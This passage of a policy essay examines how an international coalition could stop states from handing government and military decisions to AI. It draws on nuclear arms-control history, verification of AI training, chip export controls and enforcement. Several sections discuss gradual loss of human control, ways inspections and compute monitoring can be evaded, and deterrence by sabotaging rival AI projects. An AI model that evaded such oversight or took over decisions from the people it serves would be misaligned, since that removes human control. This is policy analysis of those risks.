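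The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to withdraw on three months' notice. The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea for withdrawing, and waited until it had tested missiles and then a bomb in 2006. By 2025 North Korea had assembled around 50 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Like Japan in 1934, North Korea had left legally, which made it harder for other members to treat its departure as an offence. A treaty against handing control to AI would need to penalize withdrawal, or at least make a departing member give up what it had gained as a member.

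### Iran from the 2015 deal to the end of 2026

Iran stayed in the treaty but enriched more uranium than its civilian reactors needed. In a 2015 deal with six powers, it agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67% and to admit more inspectors, and the powers lifted sanctions. The deal also prevented Russia or China from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If any of the six powers complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which another permanent member could veto.

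The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. By the IAEA's estimate, about 42 kilograms of this material is enough for one bomb if a state enriches it further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

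On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined, that destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered a mechanism for restoring UN sanctions that a veto could not block. It worked as designed, and the sanctions returned in late September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. A coalition could copy this mechanism, but it would not make members that lost the vote stop trading with the sanctioned country.

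A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more attacks on nuclear sites. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that by that November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed facilities and could not account for the 440 kilograms, although they had visited the Bushehr power plant in September. The IAEA also did not know exactly where a further enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant in 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June that year, the day the bombing started.

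In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran answered the agency's requests by saying that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks. On 19 November *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding that Iran restore inspectors' access. Iran has been punished more heavily than any other country in this dispute, although Israel has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

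### Does bombing a programme delay it?

Israel had done something similar in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputed the popular view that the raid kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb. She found that Iraq's nuclear effort had been slow and unfocused before the raid, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons while French technicians and international inspectors were watching. After the raid, Saddam committed far more people and money to a secret uranium enrichment programme. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq came very close to acquiring a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War.

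Other attacks had better results. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed it ended Iraq's programme, and Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a wider set of attacks in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) and concluded that some had delayed the programmes they targeted. There are too few cases to settle statistically whether attacks slow programmes, and governments tend to attack the programmes that worry them most, which might have advanced quickly anyway.

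A strike on a nuclear programme can delay a bomb but make the government more likely to build one eventually. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a government will decide to build a bomb, which would take it four years. A strike adds three years to the work, but it angers or frightens the government enough to raise that chance to 80%. The strike cuts the risk of a new nuclear power from 40% to zero over the next five years, but doubles it to 80% over ten. An attack therefore makes most sense if the attacker has a plan for the time gained. In Syria, civil war kept the government from restarting its programme after the strike.

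Strikes can also leave outsiders knowing less about what remains. After the strike on Osirak, Iraq moved its work to sites unknown to outsiders, and since June 2025 the IAEA has lost track of most of Iran's sensitive material. It is too early to say whether the attacks of 2025 and 2026 have delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely. They damaged the plants, but Iran may still have the uranium, and its leaders have seen that North Korea, which has the bomb, has not suffered a similar attack.

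A state that has stopped a banned weapons programme may find it hard to prove. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to end weapons programmes that, as Coe and Vaynman recount, Iraq had suspended by 1996. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors partly because the United States was trying to overthrow him and inspections could reveal how he protected himself. A coalition that wanted a state to take decisions back from AI would likewise get less cooperation if it also seemed to want to replace that state's government.

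### Can states restrain decisive weapons?

On a hopeful reading, this history shows that states can hold back even from weapons that might decide a war. Battleships were the most prized weapons of their day, and the strongest navies agreed to scrap dozens of them. Sweden had the skills to build a nuclear bomb and studied the idea for years, but gave it up in the 1960s even though no formal alliance protected the country. About 180 states have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts chemical, biological and nuclear agreements among the successes of arms control, even though no outside body can force states to comply and the bans on chemical and biological weapons have not stopped rogue regimes.

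The less hopeful reading is that restraint lasts only if the weapon adds little military value or a great power enforces the rule on weaker states. The United States could easily give up germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. Most states without nuclear weapons either never had much use for them or depended on a power that objected. The nuclear powers have kept their own arsenals. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all attacked before any of them had a nuclear weapon, but no state bombed Russia for its nerve agents, or North Korea once it could hit back.

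The second reading explains the pattern of punishment better, but it doesn't explain Sweden or the 14 years of the Washington treaty very well. The United States and Britain limited their fleets without being forced to, because each could see what the others were building and had years to respond. Restraint among great powers therefore looks possible for a while if cheating is visible and slow to bring an advantage. Handing control to AI might also bring an advantage slowly, but other states would find it hard to see.

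Changes of government did more than punishment to end several of the violations. Yeltsin admitted the Soviet programme after the Soviet Union collapsed, Syria's new rulers opened its archives after Assad fell, and South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending. Vaynman's later research, summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, suggests that domestic upheaval can also make rivals more willing to agree to limits. A change of government may be less likely to end violations after a handover to AI. New leaders can reverse policy only if people still run the government, and an automated army or bureaucracy might make it easier for the old leaders to stay in power.

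The nuclear bargain also depends on weaker states accepting that stronger states will keep weapons they forbid to others. The United States and China could try to stop smaller countries from handing military decisions to AI while handing over their own. But a nuclear power can keep its arsenal for decades without using it, while a state that automates its army or economy would keep getting stronger. An unequal bargain could limit how many states hand control to AI, but it would not stop the race between the powers that enforce it.

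## Legal and technical analysis: defining and detecting a handover of control

The Washington naval treaty limited the tonnage of battleships, so its members knew what they had agreed to and could check whether others complied. A treaty against handing control to AI would need to define an offence that inspectors could recognize as easily. Researchers have proposed several limits on AI, but most would not cover a handover in which people keep their jobs and titles but no longer make the decisions.

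### Where to draw the line

One possible rule, taken from the debate over autonomous weapons, is that a person must decide before a machine uses lethal force. This covers the decisions that frighten people most, and armies already have rules about who may order an attack. But diplomats have argued for years about how much the person must know, and how much time they need to think, before the decision counts as theirs. An army could let AI find the targets, rank them and time the attack, and have a lieutenant press the button. The rule also wouldn't cover decisions by tax offices, courts and companies.

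A treaty could instead bar AI systems from holding public office or owning property. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership among the possible remedies. Courts could easily apply both bans because governments keep records of appointments and title deeds. However, Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that competition gives people little reason to let AI own property. An owner can tell AI systems to make as much money as possible, never check on them, and keep the proceeds, so the treaty would forbid a step that few states or companies need to take.

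Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how much influence people still have. In the economy, researchers could track what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. In politics, they could track whether laws have become too complicated for people to follow, how far courts and security services rely on AI, and whether elections still change policy. These measures come closest to the real worry, but they are warning signs. A treaty would have to turn them into limits, and two governments could easily count the same office's decisions differently.

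The most precise candidate limits the computing that developers use to train AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would set such limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require states to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

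An inspector could check numbers like these, but they apply to the race to develop AI. The draft deliberately lets states keep using the AI they already have, so a state could comply fully while letting existing models run its ministries.

### An official who approves everything

Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant visas. One official approves every recommendation, spending eight seconds on each, and gets through 3,000 in a working day of six hours and 40 minutes. Reading a file properly takes ten minutes, so the ministry would need 75 officials to review that many carefully in a day.

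| Rule | Does the ministry break it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person must decide before lethal force | No | Nobody dies, and in an army the official's click might count as the decision |
| AI may not hold office or own property | No | The official holds the post and signs the papers |
| AI may make only a limited share of decisions | Unclear | On paper a person made all 3,000 decisions, and in practice the system did |
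| No large training runs without permission | No | The ministry trained nothing |

Inspectors might do better to check how often the official overturns the system's recommendations. If the official reviews about 3,000 cases a day, the system gets one in 1,000 wrong, and a careful official would catch half the mistakes, they should overturn about three recommendations every two days. A day without any would prove little, since that would happen by chance about a fifth of the time, but a month without any would be strong evidence that the official isn't checking carefully. This test gets weaker as the system improves. If the system makes one mistake in a million cases, a careful official would probably go a whole year without overturning anything, and their record would look the same as that of someone who never reads the files.

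The ministry could get round this by planting mistakes. Airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags. Inspectors could likewise add 100 plainly wrong recommendations to the official's queue and count how many the official catches.

A handover also means that people cannot readily take the decisions back. A ministry that has cut its visa staff from 75 to one could not do without the system, even if that one official were alert. A treaty could require each ministry to keep enough trained people to do its work, and to prove it by switching the system off for a week every year. Of all these rules, this would most clearly cover the visa office, and outsiders can count staff more easily than they can tell who is reading. It would also be expensive, because the ministry would have to pay most of the salaries it had bought the system to save.

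### Whether handing over decisions is wrong

Governments will not pay those salaries unless they think something is wrong with the visa office, and Davidson gives reasons to think there may be nothing wrong with it. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be better on every count. He compares insisting that humans decide to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Davidson judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, and he thinks handing them to such a system could increase our effective control over events. If the visa system gets one case in 1,000 wrong and careful officials got one in 50 wrong, replacing the officials cuts mistakes from 60 a day to three.

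Davidson wants strong evidence of deep alignment before a handover. He also assumes that people would keep their wealth or formal positions and have truthful AI systems to explain what is in their interests.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now leads the strategic futures team at OpenAI, doubts that most people would keep much. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), he shares the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that a state able to run without soldiers, officials and taxpayers could ignore its citizens. He thinks no amount of growth or discovery would be worth that. His essay *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as his personal view, describes competition ending human control of commerce, much as in Critch's story of the production web. Ball thinks many people in the AI industry quietly expect this.

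He concedes that people might benefit tremendously if the machines valued them. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, The Harvard Salient's account of the lecture behind the essay, reports that he still thinks people should stay in charge because they built civilization. The Salient, a student publication, objects that this doesn't explain what is valuable about human rule. It also reports that his remedies included restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalizing the industry, which would concentrate power in another way.

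Davidson and Ball are partly discussing control by different people. An AI system that faithfully serves the interior minister leaves the minister in control, and Davidson agrees that this could concentrate power to an extreme degree. Ball's objection concerns citizens, who lose control over the minister even if the system works perfectly. Because ministers negotiate treaties, a coalition may find it easier to agree on keeping AI systems under ministers' control than on preserving citizens' control over ministers.

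A compromise would be to ban handing decisions to AI only when the AI is not well aligned. Every government would then insist that its own systems were well aligned, and inspectors would have to check that claim as well as officials' habits.

### The quarrel of November 2026

AI company leaders argued about this in public after Axios published Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, on 25 November. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over where lives and safety are at stake, and that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.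 He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written a few days earlier that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

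Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building the same kind of product.

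Wang, Altman and Amodei all say in public that AI should not run society, so a treaty banning government by AI might attract signatures easily. But the quarrel shows how little its members would have agreed on. Deciding one visa application is a task, but a ministry that keeps adding such tasks can end up handing AI a large part of the country's immigration policy. Amodei said that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but he did not say where they should lie. Anthropic had told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September.

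His remark about weapons is more useful to a coalition than the general statements. Someone who would accept autonomous weapons only if an adversary deployed them first has a reason to support a mutual ban, if each side can check on the other. Without such checks, every state could use the same reasoning to deploy them as soon as one state cheats or others suspect it of cheating.

### What inspectors could learn about large-scale training

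Most research on checking compliance concerns the development race. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could oversee work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared work is what the state says it is and meets the rules, that no declared data centre is doing undeclared work, and that no data centre is hidden. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so strict inspection of known sites achieves little if nobody is looking for secret ones.

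The first step is to find the chips, and Scher and colleagues would do this by combining sales records, compulsory registration, power consumption data, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Registers would work fairly well today because most AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, but they would work badly for smuggled chips, which leave few formal records.

Baker and colleagues then describe six layers of evidence about what is going on. The readiness column draws on their assessment and on *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which says that chip monitoring must still get beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it can withstand attacks by a state.

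| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved software and keeps a log that inspectors can analyse | Some features are common in commercial chips, but a rival state could not yet rely on them |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Designs and early prototypes |
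| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work, then check that all of it adds up to the power used | Engineers could fit sensors to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now |
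| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Already possible, but hard to prove to third parties |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Several imperfect layers could also be enough in combination. If each layer had an even chance of exposing a violation, independently of the rest, all six would miss it one time in 64, and the three that rely on people would miss it one time in eight. Assuming independence is optimistic for those three, because a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Even the Soviet germ-weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, stayed largely hidden for 16 years.

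### Why a ministry leaves fewer traces

The visa system would need very little hardware. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each visa file contains 10,000 words, the system has to process 30 million words a day. An eight-chip server that processes 2,000 words a second would finish in just over four hours. Even under the draft treaty's strict limit, the ministry could keep that server without inspection.

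Power meters wouldn't help either. At a site with 100,000 chips, meters accurate to within 2% could miss 2,000 chips doing undeclared work, enough for 250 such servers. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors and staff reports would probably miss small deployments. They think network taps and security features in the chips might catch them, because these could show every use of a model.

Even with a perfect record of everything the chips did, inspectors could not tell whether people were still making the decisions, because that depends on what happens after the chips have finished. They would see visa files go in and recommendations come out, whether or not 75 officials at the ministry studied each recommendation before signing it.

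A handover of control is harder to detect in an army. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, and the only difference may be a software setting. An enemy might notice that a unit was reacting faster than any person could, but probably only once the fighting had begun.

A handover leaves some traces outside the computers. Ministries publish staff numbers, buy software under contract, and sometimes change the law to let a system decide. The pattern of visa decisions might shift across thousands of cases on the day the supplier updates its model. Former officials know who used to read the files. These clues could justify asking questions, but each has innocent explanations, and a government that wanted to hide a handover could keep staff at their desks after they had stopped making the decisions.

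### Inspections that reveal too much

To find out whether a general still makes his own decisions, inspectors would have to watch him make them. They would then also learn what he knows about his enemies, how quickly he can respond and what he would attack first.

Coe and Vaynman see this as the main obstacle to arms control. A state must reveal enough to convince its rivals that it is complying, but not so much that they could use the information to defeat it. If convincing them requires revealing more than is safe, no agreement is possible, even when every state would be better off with one. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, applies the argument to AI and adds that some arms agreements rest on rivals accepting that they are roughly equal. States that expect an AI race to produce a lasting monopoly may not accept that.

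*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that advances in tools such as small satellites and AI can make both inspections more informative and espionage more effective, so a state may become less willing to let inspectors in.

The conflict is worse when inspectors can't tell the forbidden use of a technology from the permitted one, and when they see a lot else while they look. Long-range rockets have few uses apart from attack and space launch, so an inspector at a rocket site learns little about the rest of the armed forces. An inspector who comes to a shipyard to count battleships, however, also sees the other vessels. AI for offices and headquarters has both problems, because its supervised and unsupervised uses look the same and the state may be using it everywhere.

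States have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those inspectors counted missiles and warheads and did not observe how commanders made decisions.

Baker and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the conflict, at least for training. Equipment that both sides have vetted would examine the secret data and report only whether it complied with the rules. Similarly, a ministry could have a sealed device that recorded how its officials handled planted mistakes and gave inspectors only the score. A visa office might tolerate this, but an army would be less willing, because an enemy could learn even from the score how easily false information could fool its commanders.

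### Losing the ability to check

Barnett asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. He lists 15 developments that could cause this, in four groups: hardware, training thresholds, dangerous models and politics. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse and another six difficult.

Chips are hard to track once they spread. Smugglers move them without records, governments may stockpile them before a ban, and some will end up in military data centres that no state wants to open to inspectors. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make the best ones.

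Training thresholds become less effective as methods improve. Developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, each within the limit. They also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would therefore take 10²² in about four years at the slowest rate, or in just over one year at the fastest. By the earlier arithmetic, someone could then train it in a week on 16 unmonitored chips. For this reason, the draft treaty also restricts research, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Inspectors would learn much less from interviews if AI systems did the research, and Anthropic's figures for September suggest that these systems already do much of the programming.

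Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove that every copy has been deleted. The leading models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government that promised to reverse a handover, for example by returning visa decisions to people, could not prove that it had deleted the AI system, so inspectors would have to look for evidence that people were making those decisions again.

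The political group includes states that refuse inspections, companies that lobby against limits, and societies that come to depend on AI. Of the 15, dependence is the closest to a handover of control. Barnett rates it difficult to reverse and expects it to make limits on AI more costly and less popular.

Governments may not notice when they pass a point of no return. Barnett explains that nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to tell whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments faced similar uncertainty, and every group failed when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range. Barnett therefore recommends that governments act early, with steps that cost relatively little, such as locating chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and paying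 for better monitoring devices.

These steps would do little to reveal a handover. To detect one, governments could begin by recording how many people in each office make decisions and how often they overrule the software. If nobody collects those figures while people are still doing the work, inspectors in ten years will have no baseline for the visa office.

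## The AI supply chain: what a coalition could withhold, and when it might use force

A coalition that caught a state handing control to AI would still need a way to hurt it, and the obvious one is to withhold hardware. AI runs on specialized chips that very few companies can make, and those companies rely on a few others for machines, memory and materials. Most of these companies are in the United States or in places that depend on it for protection, so the coalition's power to cut off chips varies greatly with the offender.

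### Who controls each stage

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* and the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict* both describe a supply chain in which a single company or country dominates each of several stages. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates where the chips end up.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments that could cut off supply |
|---|---|---|
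| Chip design | Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of AI computing power, then Google and Amazon | United States |
| Manufacture | TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip | Taiwan |
| Packaging, which joins processors to memory | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |
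| Rare earths, gallium and germanium | Chinese refiners | China |
| Data centres | Five American companies, which owned 71% of AI computing power in late 2025 | United States |
| Leading models | American companies, with Chinese ones some months behind | United States and China |

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% has gone to all other countries.

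Because the stages follow one another, a state that controls any one of them can interrupt the whole chain. Taiwan could do it alone. TechSpot reports that even chips from TSMC's factory in Arizona have had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. South Korea could badly disrupt production but not stop it entirely, because Micron, an American company, also makes memory chips. The Netherlands could stop selling chipmaking machines, but factories that already own them would keep running for some time.

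A chokepoint makes the problem easier than it was for the ten states, whose sanctions failed unless eight of them joined. One willing state may be enough, but it would also be the only target of the offender's retaliation.

| Offender | Who could cut off its chips | How it could respond |
|---|---|---|
| A small country | The United States, probably alone | Smuggle chips or rent computing abroad |
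| China | The United States with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Withhold minerals, smuggle chips and make its own |
| The United States | Taiwan, or South Korea and the Netherlands more slowly | Withdraw military protection, chip designs and access to its market |

The two states best placed to lead a race to hand control to AI are therefore the hardest to cut off. The only governments that could deny chips to the United States count on American help, and Taiwan would risk losing the support it would need against a Chinese invasion.

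An embargo would also leave the offender with the chips it already had. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If an offender's stock had been growing at that rate, it would have 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had after one year of an embargo, and 16% after two. That would seriously handicap it in the development race but matter much less for a handover, since the visa ministry needed only one server with eight chips.

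### Four years of American chip controls

The American effort to keep advanced chips from China is the closest thing to a trial of such an embargo. It is not a punishment for breaking an AI agreement, but its results show how well chokepoints work against a large country determined to get around them.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and a year later it tightened the rules. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of those machines, adopted their own controls in 2023. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes the bottlenecks in Chinese chip production to these joint controls.

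Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power will be less than 4% of that of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips contain foreign high-bandwidth memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

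China might have struggled to make advanced chips even without the export controls. Simpler chips offer a rough comparison, because Chinese companies could still buy the tools to make them, as AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* points out. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) predicts a surge in Chinese production of these simpler chips that could drive other countries' manufacturers out of business. But advanced chips are also harder to make, so the controls may not explain the whole difference.

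Smugglers have undone part of the effect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. American prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

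The smuggled chips could supply much of the computing needed for a handover. At eight chips per server, 660,000 of them would fill more than 80,000 servers like the visa ministry's.

### Washington changes its mind, and Beijing hits back

American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules, and in July it lifted the restriction. By then China had reasons to favour its own chips, and it limited H20 imports itself. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as far better for training AI than anything else available in China. By November 2026 he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but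 offers little results* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he also suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips might qualify in two or three years.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted on a large gap in the controls, which had let Chinese companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also extends licensing, with some exceptions, to all buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

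The department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This resembles Axelrod's metanorm, under which agents punish those who fail to punish. But enforcement also had problems within the United States. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the department itself had ignored smuggling. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia a week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

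Companies in the enforcing country have a motive to resist because they lose sales. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, models a case in which American chip companies lose the Chinese market and Washington does not use its power to control foreign goods made with American technology. Competitors in Europe, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China could then take those sales. A coalition would therefore need all the main suppliers to join, or a way to make the others comply.

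China has its own chokepoints. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in motors and many weapons. China and the United States agreed on a truce that October and later extended it to 10 January 2027. China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November 2026. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new chip rule. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to an interruption in chip supplies. Still, the threat of losing minerals gives Washington a reason not to press China too hard.

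The controls have clearly limited China's computing power, but they have done less to hold back the quality of its AI. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to halt superintelligence, thought in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. There is also little sign that the controls have made Beijing change its policies, though that was not their main purpose. A coalition could therefore expect a chip embargo to weaken a large offender, but not necessarily to make it give in.

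### From a complaint to an air strike

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues combines an embargo with a series of stronger penalties. Only members could own AI chips that might be used to build superintelligence, so a country that stayed out would lose its supply, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost theirs. If one member suspected another of cheating, the dispute would go through these steps:

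1. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to an executive council, which can order an inspection. Inspectors must get access within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions.
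4. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, members can take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

Members could skip steps in an emergency, and could use force against states that had never signed. To prevent abuse, the draft requires a state that attacks to say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The attacker may not annex territory or try to change the target's government, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. These limits partly answer Iacoviello's point that penalties coerce only if the target believes they will end.

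The treaty's weak point is its council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. To address this, the draft lets any member take protective action on its own if it has credible evidence. Against a small country, the treaty would work rather like a court with the United States and China as judges, but between those two it would depend on each threatening to attack the other.

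Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a government whose data centres had just been bombed would be unlikely to agree that the attack was justified.

Force is poorly suited to dealing with a handover. Scher and colleagues want to stop a few large projects before they produce something dangerous, and bombing the chips would do that. If a state had already put AI in charge of its hospitals, power grid and welfare payments, bombing the chips would mainly hurt the people who depended on those services. If the coalition attacked an automated army instead, it would start the kind of war that the army was built to fight.

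### Would leaders carry out the threat?

Barnett lists a lack of credible enforcement as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Leaders might sign a treaty and then refuse to use force when somebody broke it. But he argues that leaders worried enough to hold back their own AI would probably be worried enough to stop other countries.

That is plausible when the offender is weak, but less convincing when it has nuclear weapons. Suppose a president gives up superintelligence because she thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but a rival goes ahead. If bombing the rival's data centres had a 15% chance of starting a nuclear war she thought would be just as bad, she would not order the attack, even though she was as worried about AI as before.

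The argument is even weaker for a handover. A government that keeps people in charge at home because it values their control over their own country would not necessarily go to war over who makes decisions in another country. Barnett's reply depends on each country's restraint protecting everyone from the same disaster, which is much truer of restraint in building dangerous systems than of restraint in handing over control.

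### Deterrence by sabotage

States might threaten one another's AI projects without any treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. (Wang is the Meta executive who later objected to handing society over to AI.)

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a bid for dominance through AI threatens every other state whether it succeeds or fails. If the project's makers lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if they keep control, they may be able to dictate to everyone else. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, for example by secretly spoiling a training run or attacking the data centre. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers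 are already in this position.

This form of deterrence has other problems, but it largely avoids second-order free riding, because a state threatened by the project may find sabotage worthwhile even without help.

The most basic problem is that nobody has agreed what counts as a bid for dominance. A large training run could be for a better chatbot or a decisive weapon, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Nuclear deterrence also relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but a saboteur has to guess what a project will do and act before it succeeds. If five states each had a 5% chance a year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23% a year.

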